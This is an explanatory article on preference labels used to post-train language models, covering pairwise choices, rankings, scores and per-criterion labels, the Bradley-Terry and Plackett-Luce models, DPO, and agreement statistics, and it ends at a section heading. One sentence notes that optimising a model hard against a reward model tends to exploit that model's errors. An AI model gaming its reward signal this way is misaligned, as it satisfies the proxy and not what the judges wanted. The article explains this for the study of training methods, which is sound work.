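# Pairwise, listwise and per-criterion preference labels for training language models

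## Kinds of preference label and how they train a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. After this stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a description of the year 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

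That further training, called post-training, uses several kinds of signal. Developers can show the model good answers to imitate, or check its answers automatically, for example by comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known one. Much of what people want from an answer fits neither method. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, and good examples are slow to write. But people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives this as the reason for collecting judgements. Developers gather judgements of a model's responses, known as preference labels, and adjust the model towards the responses that the judges favoured. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

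A preference label can be a choice between two responses, a ranking of several, a score for one, or a set of judgments on separate qualities, and each form carries different information.

### From one judgement to an updated model

Suppose a user asks a model, "My train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" The answer is 16:25, and the model produces these four responses.

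| Response | Text | Correct | Brief | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "You arrive at 16:25. Have a good journey!" | yes | yes | yes |
| B | A friendly page that converts 95 minutes to hours, explains the 24-hour clock, adds the time in stages and ends at 16:25 | yes | no | yes |
| C | "You'll be there at 16:45 sharp. Enjoy the ride!" | no | yes | yes |
| D | "16:25. You could have added that up yourself." | yes | yes | no |

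One model can produce all four responses to the same prompt because it picks its words partly at random. Developers prefer to collect labels on responses from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because models write differently. A judge reads A and C and picks A. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (C).

The standard pipeline trains a reward model on many thousands of such records. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response instead of more text. Training adjusts the model to score A above C. The size of the adjustment comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two responses' hidden qualities into the probability that a judge chooses one over the other. Once trained, the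 reward model can grade responses that no judge has read.

The language model then writes new responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what the judges wanted and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the procedure as a loop, in which new responses lead to new questions for the judge and then to a new reward model. According to Lambert, Meta went through 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

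Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a shorter route that researchers introduced in 2023. It uses the same records and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For each record, DPO measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of A compared with a frozen copy of the original model, and does the same for C. It then adjusts the parameters so that A gains on C. The reward is implicit in the language model itself:

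reward(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the frozen copy's probability. The constant β sets the balance between following the labels and staying close to the frozen copy. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly produce the largest updates. DPO takes less compute and is easier to get working than training with a reward model, but in its basic form it learns only from responses already in the dataset. A reward model can grade new responses as the language model changes.

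The judge may be a person or another language model. An LLM judge receives written instructions, the prompt and the responses, and returns a verdict in the requested format. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Noise averages out over many labels but a shared bias doesn't, so the dataset with more consistent labels can be more misleading. LLM judges can also replace the reward model during training. *IRPM* (2026) classifies these judges as pairwise, listwise or pointwise, depending on whether they compare two responses, order several or score one.

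Developers also use these labels to evaluate finished models, by counting how often judges prefer one model's responses to another's. Training and evaluation can use the same reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a production chat system, describes one reward model that scores responses singly and another that takes two at once. The developers used the first to guide reinforcement learning and both to calculate win rates for evaluation. Reusing the first model saves work, but an error in it can then affect both training and evaluation.

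### Three separate choices

Whoever designs a preference label makes three separate decisions: how many responses the judge sees, how fine the scale is, and whether the judge weighs all qualities together or one at a time. People often talk about "pairwise" and "rubric" labels as if they differed along only one dimension. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction, treating absolute versus relative feedback as one dimension and feedback on a whole behaviour versus one feature of it as another.

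To see what each format records, imagine a judge who cares most about correctness, then about tone, and least about length.

| Format | Label for the train question |
|---|---|
| Comparison of B and C | B is better |
| Comparison of B and C on a five-step scale | B is much better |
| Ranking of all four | A, B, D, C |
| Score from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, D 3, C 1 |
| Per-criterion labels, yes or no | A passes all three; B fails on brevity, C on correctness, D on politeness |
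| Comparison of B and C on brevity alone | C is better |

The last row combines two formats, and its verdict is the opposite of the first row's. The five-step row shows that a comparison can also record how strongly the rater prefers one response. Some early RLHF work used an eight-step scale between two responses, with no middle option, so raters couldn't declare a tie. The developers still reduced each answer to chosen and rejected before training.

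Some labels can be worked out from others. The ranking contains the verdicts on all six possible pairs. Per-criterion labels yield comparisons too, once someone fixes the weights: with 3 points for correctness, 2 for politeness and 1 for brevity, the totals are A 6, B 5, D 4 and C 3, which reproduces the ranking. With equal weights B, C and D tie. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this derivation runs only one way. "A is better than C" doesn't reveal whether C was wrong, wordy or rude. (A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached.)

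Unlike a score, a ranking also doesn't show whether any of the responses is good. If all four had given the wrong time, one would still have ranked first.

Experiments confirm that these choices can be made separately. *MENLO* (2025), which tested LLM judges on responses in 47 languages, asked for a score on each response but varied how many responses the judge saw at once. Judges that saw two responses scored more accurately than judges that saw one, and their scores identified the preferred response more often, with gains of up to 18.0%. Showing a judge a second response can therefore improve its scores even when no comparison is needed. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested per-criterion judgments, with one or two responses in view, on human preferences between pieces of code. A method that checked each criterion on one response at a time and added up the results predicted 47.5% of the preferences.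 A different method, adapted to compare the two responses on each criterion, predicted 61.8%, only 1.4 points more than a single holistic comparison. The two per-criterion methods also differed in other ways, so the whole gap between them can't be attributed to the format.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combined relative and absolute labels in one system, for search results rather than chat. An LLM judge scored ten documents at a time against one another, and the system kept only the differences between their scores. The judge also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The relative scores set the order within a search, and the yes-or-no answers put different searches on a common scale. Adding the yes-or-no answers raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average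 human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Studies of labels usually report how far judges agree, and they use a handful of statistics for it. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

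Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs, each prefers the first response in 50 of them, and they agree on 84. They would agree on half by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68, which is respectable. Now suppose they mark 100 responses as correct or incorrect, each marks 90 as correct, and they again agree on 84. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa drops to 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, and the same 84% agreement is little better than chance.

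Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales and counts a 5 against a 1 as a larger disagreement than a 5 against a 4. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses a version that squares the distance between ratings. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a customary minimum for good agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. The three LLM judges in that study averaged 0.118.

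Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it works with any number of judges, missing data and several types of scale. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean systematic disagreement (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025). Imbalanced labels lower alpha, as they do kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found four sets of human labels with raw agreement above 85% but alpha below 0.45, all in tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. A low alpha may therefore reflect rare labels more than careless judges, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentage agreement alongside alpha.

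Rank correlation is the appropriate measure of agreement for rankings and scores. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's version correlates the positions that items hold in two rankings. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one judge ranks the train responses A, B, D, C and another ranks them A, D, B, C, they differ on one pair of six. Kendall's correlation is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67, and Spearman's is 0.80.

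### Why agreement is not correctness

Two judges who both like a confident, friendly tone will prefer C to D, and so agree on a wrong label.

LLM judges can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLM judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right almost always. Kohli calculated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in rubric grading, where judges agreed more with each other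 than with the human labels. Shared errors can even raise a reliability statistic (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026), so the judge with the best coefficient need not be the most accurate.

Checking a judge against people doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had both rated. The same LLM judge correlated 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but what they were rating had almost nothing to do with what the experts were rating. The experts had seen one another's first-round scores before rating again, so the panels differed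 in procedure as well as in people, and the data cannot show that either panel was right. The way agreement is counted can matter too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

The arrival time has a right answer, but whether D's rudeness is worse than B's length depends on what somebody prefers, and better statistics won't change that. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with rating tasks that have more than one reasonable answer, and notes that forcing raters to pick one option hides this. The problem is worse for anyone comparing label formats. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that each method of assessment is itself a definition of quality, so one method can't serve as the standard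 for testing another.

Researchers have to use substitutes. One is to create responses whose order of quality is known in advance. Yang and colleagues prompted a single model to write each legal document at three levels of quality, then tested which kind of label recovered the intended order. Where answers can be checked, researchers can pair a correct response with an incorrect one. These methods cover only the differences that somebody thought to construct. Another substitute is agreement with experts, which covers subtler qualities but also reflects any biases the experts share.

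The remaining substitute is to train a model on the labels and measure how good it is. This is the closest test of what the labels are for, but it is slow because each format needs its own training run. Someone must also judge the trained model, which brings back the original problem unless the test has checkable answers. Many studies stop before training the language model and report how accurately a reward model predicts held-out preferences. Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model learns to predict choices, and a better predictor does not always produce a better language model.

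## Choosing between two responses

Comparisons are easy for the judge, who reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Converting thousands of these picks into rewards requires a theory of how people choose, and most reward models use one from the 1920s.

### From a choice to a probability

Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on two days may pick a different one each time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone based a method of measurement on this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that a sample's apparent quality varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The better sample wins slightly more than half the time when the two are nearly equal and nearly always when they are far apart, so its share of wins measures the distance between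 them.

In Thurstone's simplest case, the fluctuation is the same size for every sample and serves as the unit. The distance between two samples is then 1.4142 × x, where x is the win rate converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. A sample that wins 62% of the time has an x of 0.31, so it is 0.44 units better than the other.

The Bradley-Terry model keeps the idea and changes the curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to measure the strength of players, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If responses i and j have hidden qualities u_i and u_j, then

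P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap in quality into a probability between 0 and 1. With suitable units, its curve is nearly the same as Thurstone's, as *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) illustrates, so it makes little difference which one a developer uses.

Take the train question again, but with a judge who minds rudeness even more than a wrong arrival time. Suppose the hidden qualities are 1.0 for A (correct, brief and polite), 0.5 for B (correct but long), 0 for C (wrong) and −0.5 for D (rude). A beats B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, C with probability 0.73 and D with probability 0.82. B also beats C with probability 0.62, because the gap between them is also 0.5.

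### From a probability to a reward

Nobody can observe the hidden qualities, so the reward model has to estimate them from choices. Training minimises this loss over all the recorded pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the judge's choice. Suppose the judge picks A over B. If the model gives both the same reward, the loss is 0.69 and training pushes A's reward up relative to B's. If A's reward is higher by 3, the loss is only 0.05 and the push is very weak. If B's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the push is strong.

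The same judge picks B over A in 38% of repeated choices, and training on each of those choices narrows the gap between the two rewards. These updates balance the ones from choices of A when σ(gap) = 0.62, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5, the true difference. The judge's inconsistency therefore lets the reward model learn how far apart the responses are. If the judge picked A every time, a larger gap would always give a smaller loss, and the gap would grow until something else stopped it.

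The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of all four train responses doesn't change the loss, so rewards have no natural zero and a positive reward doesn't show that a response is good. The added constant could also differ between prompts, since no label compares a train answer with a poem. Fang and colleagues note that an overall ranking requires a connected network of comparisons, and labels collected within prompts don't connect responses to different prompts. A reward model will still give 3.1 to a train answer and 1.4 to a poem, but the labels don't show that the train answer is better.

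Some uses require only the correct order of responses, such as when a developer generates ten responses to a prompt and keeps the best. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve this order.

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and only when both are equally likely. If the judge picks A over D 82% of the time, the choice yields 0.69 bits on average. The choice also doesn't record the judge's reason, so a reward model has to infer from other pairs which qualities swayed the judge.

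### Ties, invalid pairs and strength

The basic model doesn't let a judge declare a tie, although *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that ties are frequent when people compare chatbots. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold below which a perceived difference counts as a tie. (*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) credits Glenn and David with doing the same for Thurstone's model in 1960.) Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. With either method, ties become more likely as the responses get closer in quality.

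*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both versions into DPO and sets them so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With that setting, Rao and Kupper's formula gives A a 35% chance of beating B, a 17% chance of losing and a 48% chance of a tie. A's chance of a tie with D is lower, at 33%.

Most developers discard ties instead. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers removed pairs of similar responses before DPO training. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs, each with a nominal winner, made models trained with ordinary DPO worse at the task, which supports discarding such pairs for that method. The two versions with a tie option could use the same pairs without this loss because they push the two rewards together on a tie. However, the ties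 were picked out by an automatic measure, and human ties may be messier. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that ignoring ties distorts the measured strength of preferences, but it also had no human-labelled ties to test on.

Another approach is to forbid ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators seven options. Six were "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, and the seventh was "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. The seventh option partly makes up for the lack of ties, because without it the less bad of two useless answers would enter the dataset as an ordinary winner.

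Three to five annotators judged each pair and weren't allowed to choose a tie, but 22% of the pairs still came out at zero when the three most similar verdicts were averaged. The developers dropped these, along with the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest verdicts were too far apart. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels and 0.878 for those that remained. Much of that rise is automatic because the procedure selects for agreement, so the raw figure is a better guide to how well people agree on the direction and strength of a preference.

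If a dataset grades the strength of each preference, the loss can use those grades. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the table's example, the judge marked the chosen response "much better", and the reward model already scores it 2 higher than the rejected response. The last column shows how strongly the loss still pushes the two scores apart.

| Loss | Formula | Value | Push |
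|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Margin | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m) | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The margin loss is based on the assumption that grades translate directly into units of reward, so a "much better" response should lead by at least 3, and a lead of 2 still counts as a mistake. The formula is the same as Rao and Kupper's for a win, with the strength grade in place of their threshold. Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

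Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which makes no assumption about distance. It treats a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the dataset, which assumes that such a pair should count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This assumption seems safer, and in their tests the scaled loss gave the most accurate reward model of the three.

Preference strength can also be inferred from how long annotators take to choose. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some annotators are quick at everything, so the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately by speed and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps between the two responses. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry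 model with 61–83% of the data.

### Where a single reward breaks down

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it always ranks responses in one order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C under the model, then the probability that A beats C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. Four responses have six pairwise probabilities, but the model has only three free parameters to fit them. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case that no set of scores can fit.

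Pooling labels from several people can produce such a cycle even when each person is consistent. For example, three judges might rank the train responses from best to worst. One minds rudeness most and length least, and ranks them B, C, D. Another minds length most and errors least, and ranks them C, D, B. The third minds errors most and rudeness least, and ranks them D, B, C. B then beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by two votes to one. A reward model trained on these votes can do no better than give all three responses the same reward and predict an even split for every pair.

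Training doesn't have to rely on a single reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) aims for what game theorists call a von Neumann winner, a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy would choose at random among B, C and D.

Pooling can also put the wrong response ahead. Suppose 60% of judges prefer B to D by a gap of 2, and the other 40% hate long answers and prefer D by a gap of 5. On average, D is better by 0.8. But B wins 88% of the first group's choices and 1% of the second's, or 53% overall, so the reward model scores B slightly higher. This happens because the curve flattens at both ends, so a vote from a judge with a very strong preference counts for little more than one from a judge with a moderate preference. Thurstone saw a version of this problem in 1927, when he extended his law from one judge to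 a group on condition that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that such a reward model represents a "mythical user", and they calculate how badly it can serve real users. Their results depend on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. If each user supplies a single comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best achievable average satisfaction is about β/2 times what the method delivers. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model near its starting point. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and a typical group of annotators may lose far less.

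Even a single judge combines several qualities into one verdict. The verdict doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each quality, and those weights may change from prompt to prompt.

### Two models that each win on a different prompt

Developers choose the better response to each prompt in order to get a better model overall. A change in training usually improves the responses to some prompts and worsens the responses to others. Whitfill and Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that it isn't always possible to tell which model is better overall from choices between responses to the same prompt.

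To prove this, suppose two models differ on only two prompts. On the train question, model 1 gives the correct answer A and model 2 gives the wrong answer C. When asked for a birthday message, model 2 writes a slightly warmer one. Two developers both prefer A to C and both prefer the warmer message, but one runs a travel service and wants model 1, while the other sells greeting cards and wants model 2. They would label every possible comparison of responses to either prompt the same way, so their datasets are identical, however large. Any algorithm, including RLHF and DPO, would therefore return the same model to both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model.

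Another of their theorems shows exactly what is missing. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all possible models in the same order if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and a is positive. The constant b may differ from prompt to prompt, so the lack of a common zero does no harm here. But a must be the same everywhere. Developers need a common unit, so that they can weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, and bare choices don't supply it.

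The proof requires a trade-off. If a third model gave the correct time and also wrote the warmer message, choices alone would be enough to identify it as the best. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether real training involves trade-offs by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The loss ended higher than it began on 27% of them. This suggests trade-offs are common, although a higher loss on a pair doesn't prove the model now writes a worse response.

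To measure how much better the chosen response was, one study asked five annotators the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. They labelled more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical, and some annotators instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. One pair with a high value (6.34) contained a full answer about data structures and a reply that was only a spreadsheet error. A pair with a low value (0.13) contained two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one a little more formal. Annotators reported that labelling took 6–10% longer with the extra question. On a small set of pairs that more than one annotator labelled, they agreed about 67% of the time.

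Training then fits the reward gap to the stated amount w by minimising (r_better − r_worse − w)². The DPO version, called CDPO, does the same with DPO's implicit reward.

The cleanest experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge which model was better overall. Across 401 trials, CDPO picked the model the annotator preferred 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. The information missing from choices therefore matters, but choices alone were enough in most cases, even in an experiment designed to expose the problem.

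The effect was larger in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the labels. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the comparison favours CDPO, because its labels were exact reward gaps, free of human error, while DPO was given only the sign of each gap, without the noise that would have indicated how strong each preference was.

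The results with human labels are weaker. On held-out pairs, CDPO favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, both close to chance. Weighting each pair by its stated value raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. CDPO did better on differences of substance and DPO on differences of style, which fits the theory. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that counts wins against GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%. But changing the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point moved CDPO's unweighted accuracy between 34% and 65%, a much bigger effect than switching between the two kinds of label at the main setting. The results show that the annotators' valuations contain some signal, but not how much a well-tuned system would gain.

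### What noise in the choices can reveal

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to Bradley-Terry judges, because it assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same pair. Suppose A beats C in 73% of repeated choices and the warmer birthday message wins 55% of the time. The gaps are then 1.0 and 0.2, both in log-odds, and model 1 is better overall. A judge with the greeting-card seller's priorities would produce different percentages, so the two datasets would no longer be identical.

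Wang, Liu and Jin prove this in general. If developers know the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, and it never becomes too flat, noisy choices reveal the rewards up to a constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use those rewards with little overhead. They also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown or the judge makes no errors.

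Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real annotators err in the way the model requires, and their best argument is an example. People will almost always choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both win rates are near 100%, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally important. But the win rate reflects how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. Even if the model were exactly right, large gaps would be hard to tell apart. A response ahead by 5 loses about once in 150 choices and one ahead by 6 loses about once in 400, so distinguishing them would take hundreds or thousands of labels.

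Their other objections are less convincing. They point out that most datasets contain only one choice per pair, which leaves no frequency to measure. But a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so if pairs of a certain kind split 60 to 40, it can learn that. They also report that the amounts people would pay don't follow the bell-shaped curve that they say Bradley-Terry implies. But Bradley-Terry describes the noise in repeated choices about one pair, not how gaps vary between pairs.

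Noise can have other sources. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes people who make mistakes from people whose preferences change with circumstances. An annotator who skims long programs and picks almost at random will seem not to care which program works.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that how well a model can learn from comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise in them. They model training as choosing which of a model's existing skills to apply to which prompts, when the model can't always tell which skill a prompt needs. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the result can fall short of the best by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. The usual Bradley-Terry noise, in which a response's chance of winning is proportional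 to the exponential of its quality, can remove this shortfall. If the chance is proportional to the quality itself, a shortfall remains and can be even larger, and inspecting a dataset doesn't reveal which of the two rules its annotators followed.

Rechecking is a realistic example of a skill that loses out in pairwise comparisons. A model that stops to recheck its work avoids some errors, but on questions it would have got right anyway, rechecking only makes the answer longer. Zhao and colleagues took 50 reasoning questions and paired two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. An LLM judge standing in for a human annotator preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. A count of wins doesn't show that rechecking often loses by a little but occasionally wins by a lot.

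*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) studied control tasks, where an agent takes many steps. In its experiments, replacing numerical rewards with comparisons of equal detail did not detectably worsen performance. However, its theory shows that when outcomes are partly random, comparisons can favour an action with a lower average reward, because that action wins more often but by smaller amounts.

Relying on choices alone is therefore riskiest where rare, serious faults compete with common, trivial ones, as in medical advice. Fixing this may take few extra labels. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the number of numerical judgements needed to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills, and flagging especially bad responses could supply some of them. The extra labels may not even need to be numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that,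 under reasonable assumptions, ranking the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest is enough to recover the whole scale. A developer could build this ranking from choices between two things, for example by asking whether the correct arrival time or the warmer birthday message matters more.

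## Ranking several responses at once

Developers can show a judge several responses at once, rather than two, and ask for a ranking. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise preferences, and a ranking of nine gives 36. But those preferences all come from one judgement, so a ranking of nine provides much less information than 36 separate comparisons.

### Repeated choice of the best response

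The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. A response of hidden quality u has weight e^u, and its chance of winning each step is its share of the total weight still on the list. If u₁ is the quality of the response in first place, u₂ of the one in second place and so on, then

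P(ranking) = ∏ e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_(i+1)) + … + e^(u_K))

with one factor for each place i from 1 to K − 1. Take again the judge who minds rudeness most, for whom the four train responses have qualities of 1.0 (A), 0.5 (B), 0 (C) and −0.5 (D). The order A, B, C, D requires three choices.

| Still on the list | Judge picks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 2.72 / 5.97 = 0.455 |
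| B, C, D | B | 1.65 / 3.26 = 0.506 |
| C, D | C | 1.00 / 1.61 = 0.622 |

The product is about 0.143. This order is the most likely of the 24 possible, but the judge would give a different one about six times out of seven. The reverse order has a probability of 0.007.

A reward model trains on rankings by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, with its rewards in place of the hidden qualities. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. DPO also has a Plackett-Luce version, which uses the implicit reward. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that this version reduces to ordinary DPO when the list has two responses.

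The model assumes that the rest of the list doesn't affect how two responses compare. A's odds against B are 2.72 to 1.65 whether or not C and D are in the list.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula, developers can split each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and train on those with the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D becomes A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

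Six separate comparisons of four responses have 64 possible outcomes and carry up to 6 bits. A ranking of the four has only 24 possible outcomes, because the other 40 contain a cycle, so it carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. With the qualities above, six separate comparisons carry 5.2 bits on average, and one ranking carries 4.1.

The overlap comes from pairs that share a response. If a ranking puts A over B and B over C, then A over C follows and adds no information. The first two comparisons also depend on each other. B beats C in 62% of all rankings, but in only 51% of those that put A above B, because a judge who placed B below A is more likely to have a low opinion of B. Pairs with no response in common, such as A–B and C–D, are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, but four responses can form only two such pairs at a time.

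In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This produced comparisons faster than showing them pairs, but when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A response from a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data trains the model on it eight times.

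The developers therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, which also saves a lot of computation, and the 36 differences between scores contribute to a single update. The developers also divided the loss by the number of pairs. Lambert explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the training. A list of nine would count six times as much as a list of four.

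### What longer lists gain in theory

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two ways of using a ranking. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of the reward model. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings.

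The error bound for the full-ranking method grows with K², where K is the number of responses ranked, so going from four responses to eight makes it about four times as large. The bound for splitting the ranking into pairs has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues think the K² probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real advantage of splitting. They also show that, with enough data, the full-ranking method is more precise.

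That advantage is small for lists that a person could rank, provided the Plackett-Luce model holds. If the responses are equally good, a developer who splits the rankings needs about 6.5% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision.

Neither bound shows that longer lists are better than shorter ones. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), Lee, Yi and Oh later proved that longer lists can be better if the developer selects informative responses to rank. They also found that splitting the rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better in practice.

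In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang and colleagues prove a larger reduction in questions to the judge. Their algorithm asks the judge to compare the same two responses, A and B, many times and estimates the difference in reward from how often each wins. If the judge can rank K responses at once, the algorithm can submit K/2 copies of each, pair each copy of A with a copy of B, and get K/2 independent comparisons from one ranking. The number of questions falls roughly in proportion to K, until one ranking supplies all the comparisons the algorithm needs.

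They warn that this saving may be an artifact of the model. If a list held only copies of responses A and B, a person who prefers A would rank every copy of A above every copy of B, so the list would contain only one comparison, however long it was. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to lists of very similar responses.

### Best only, best and worst, top few

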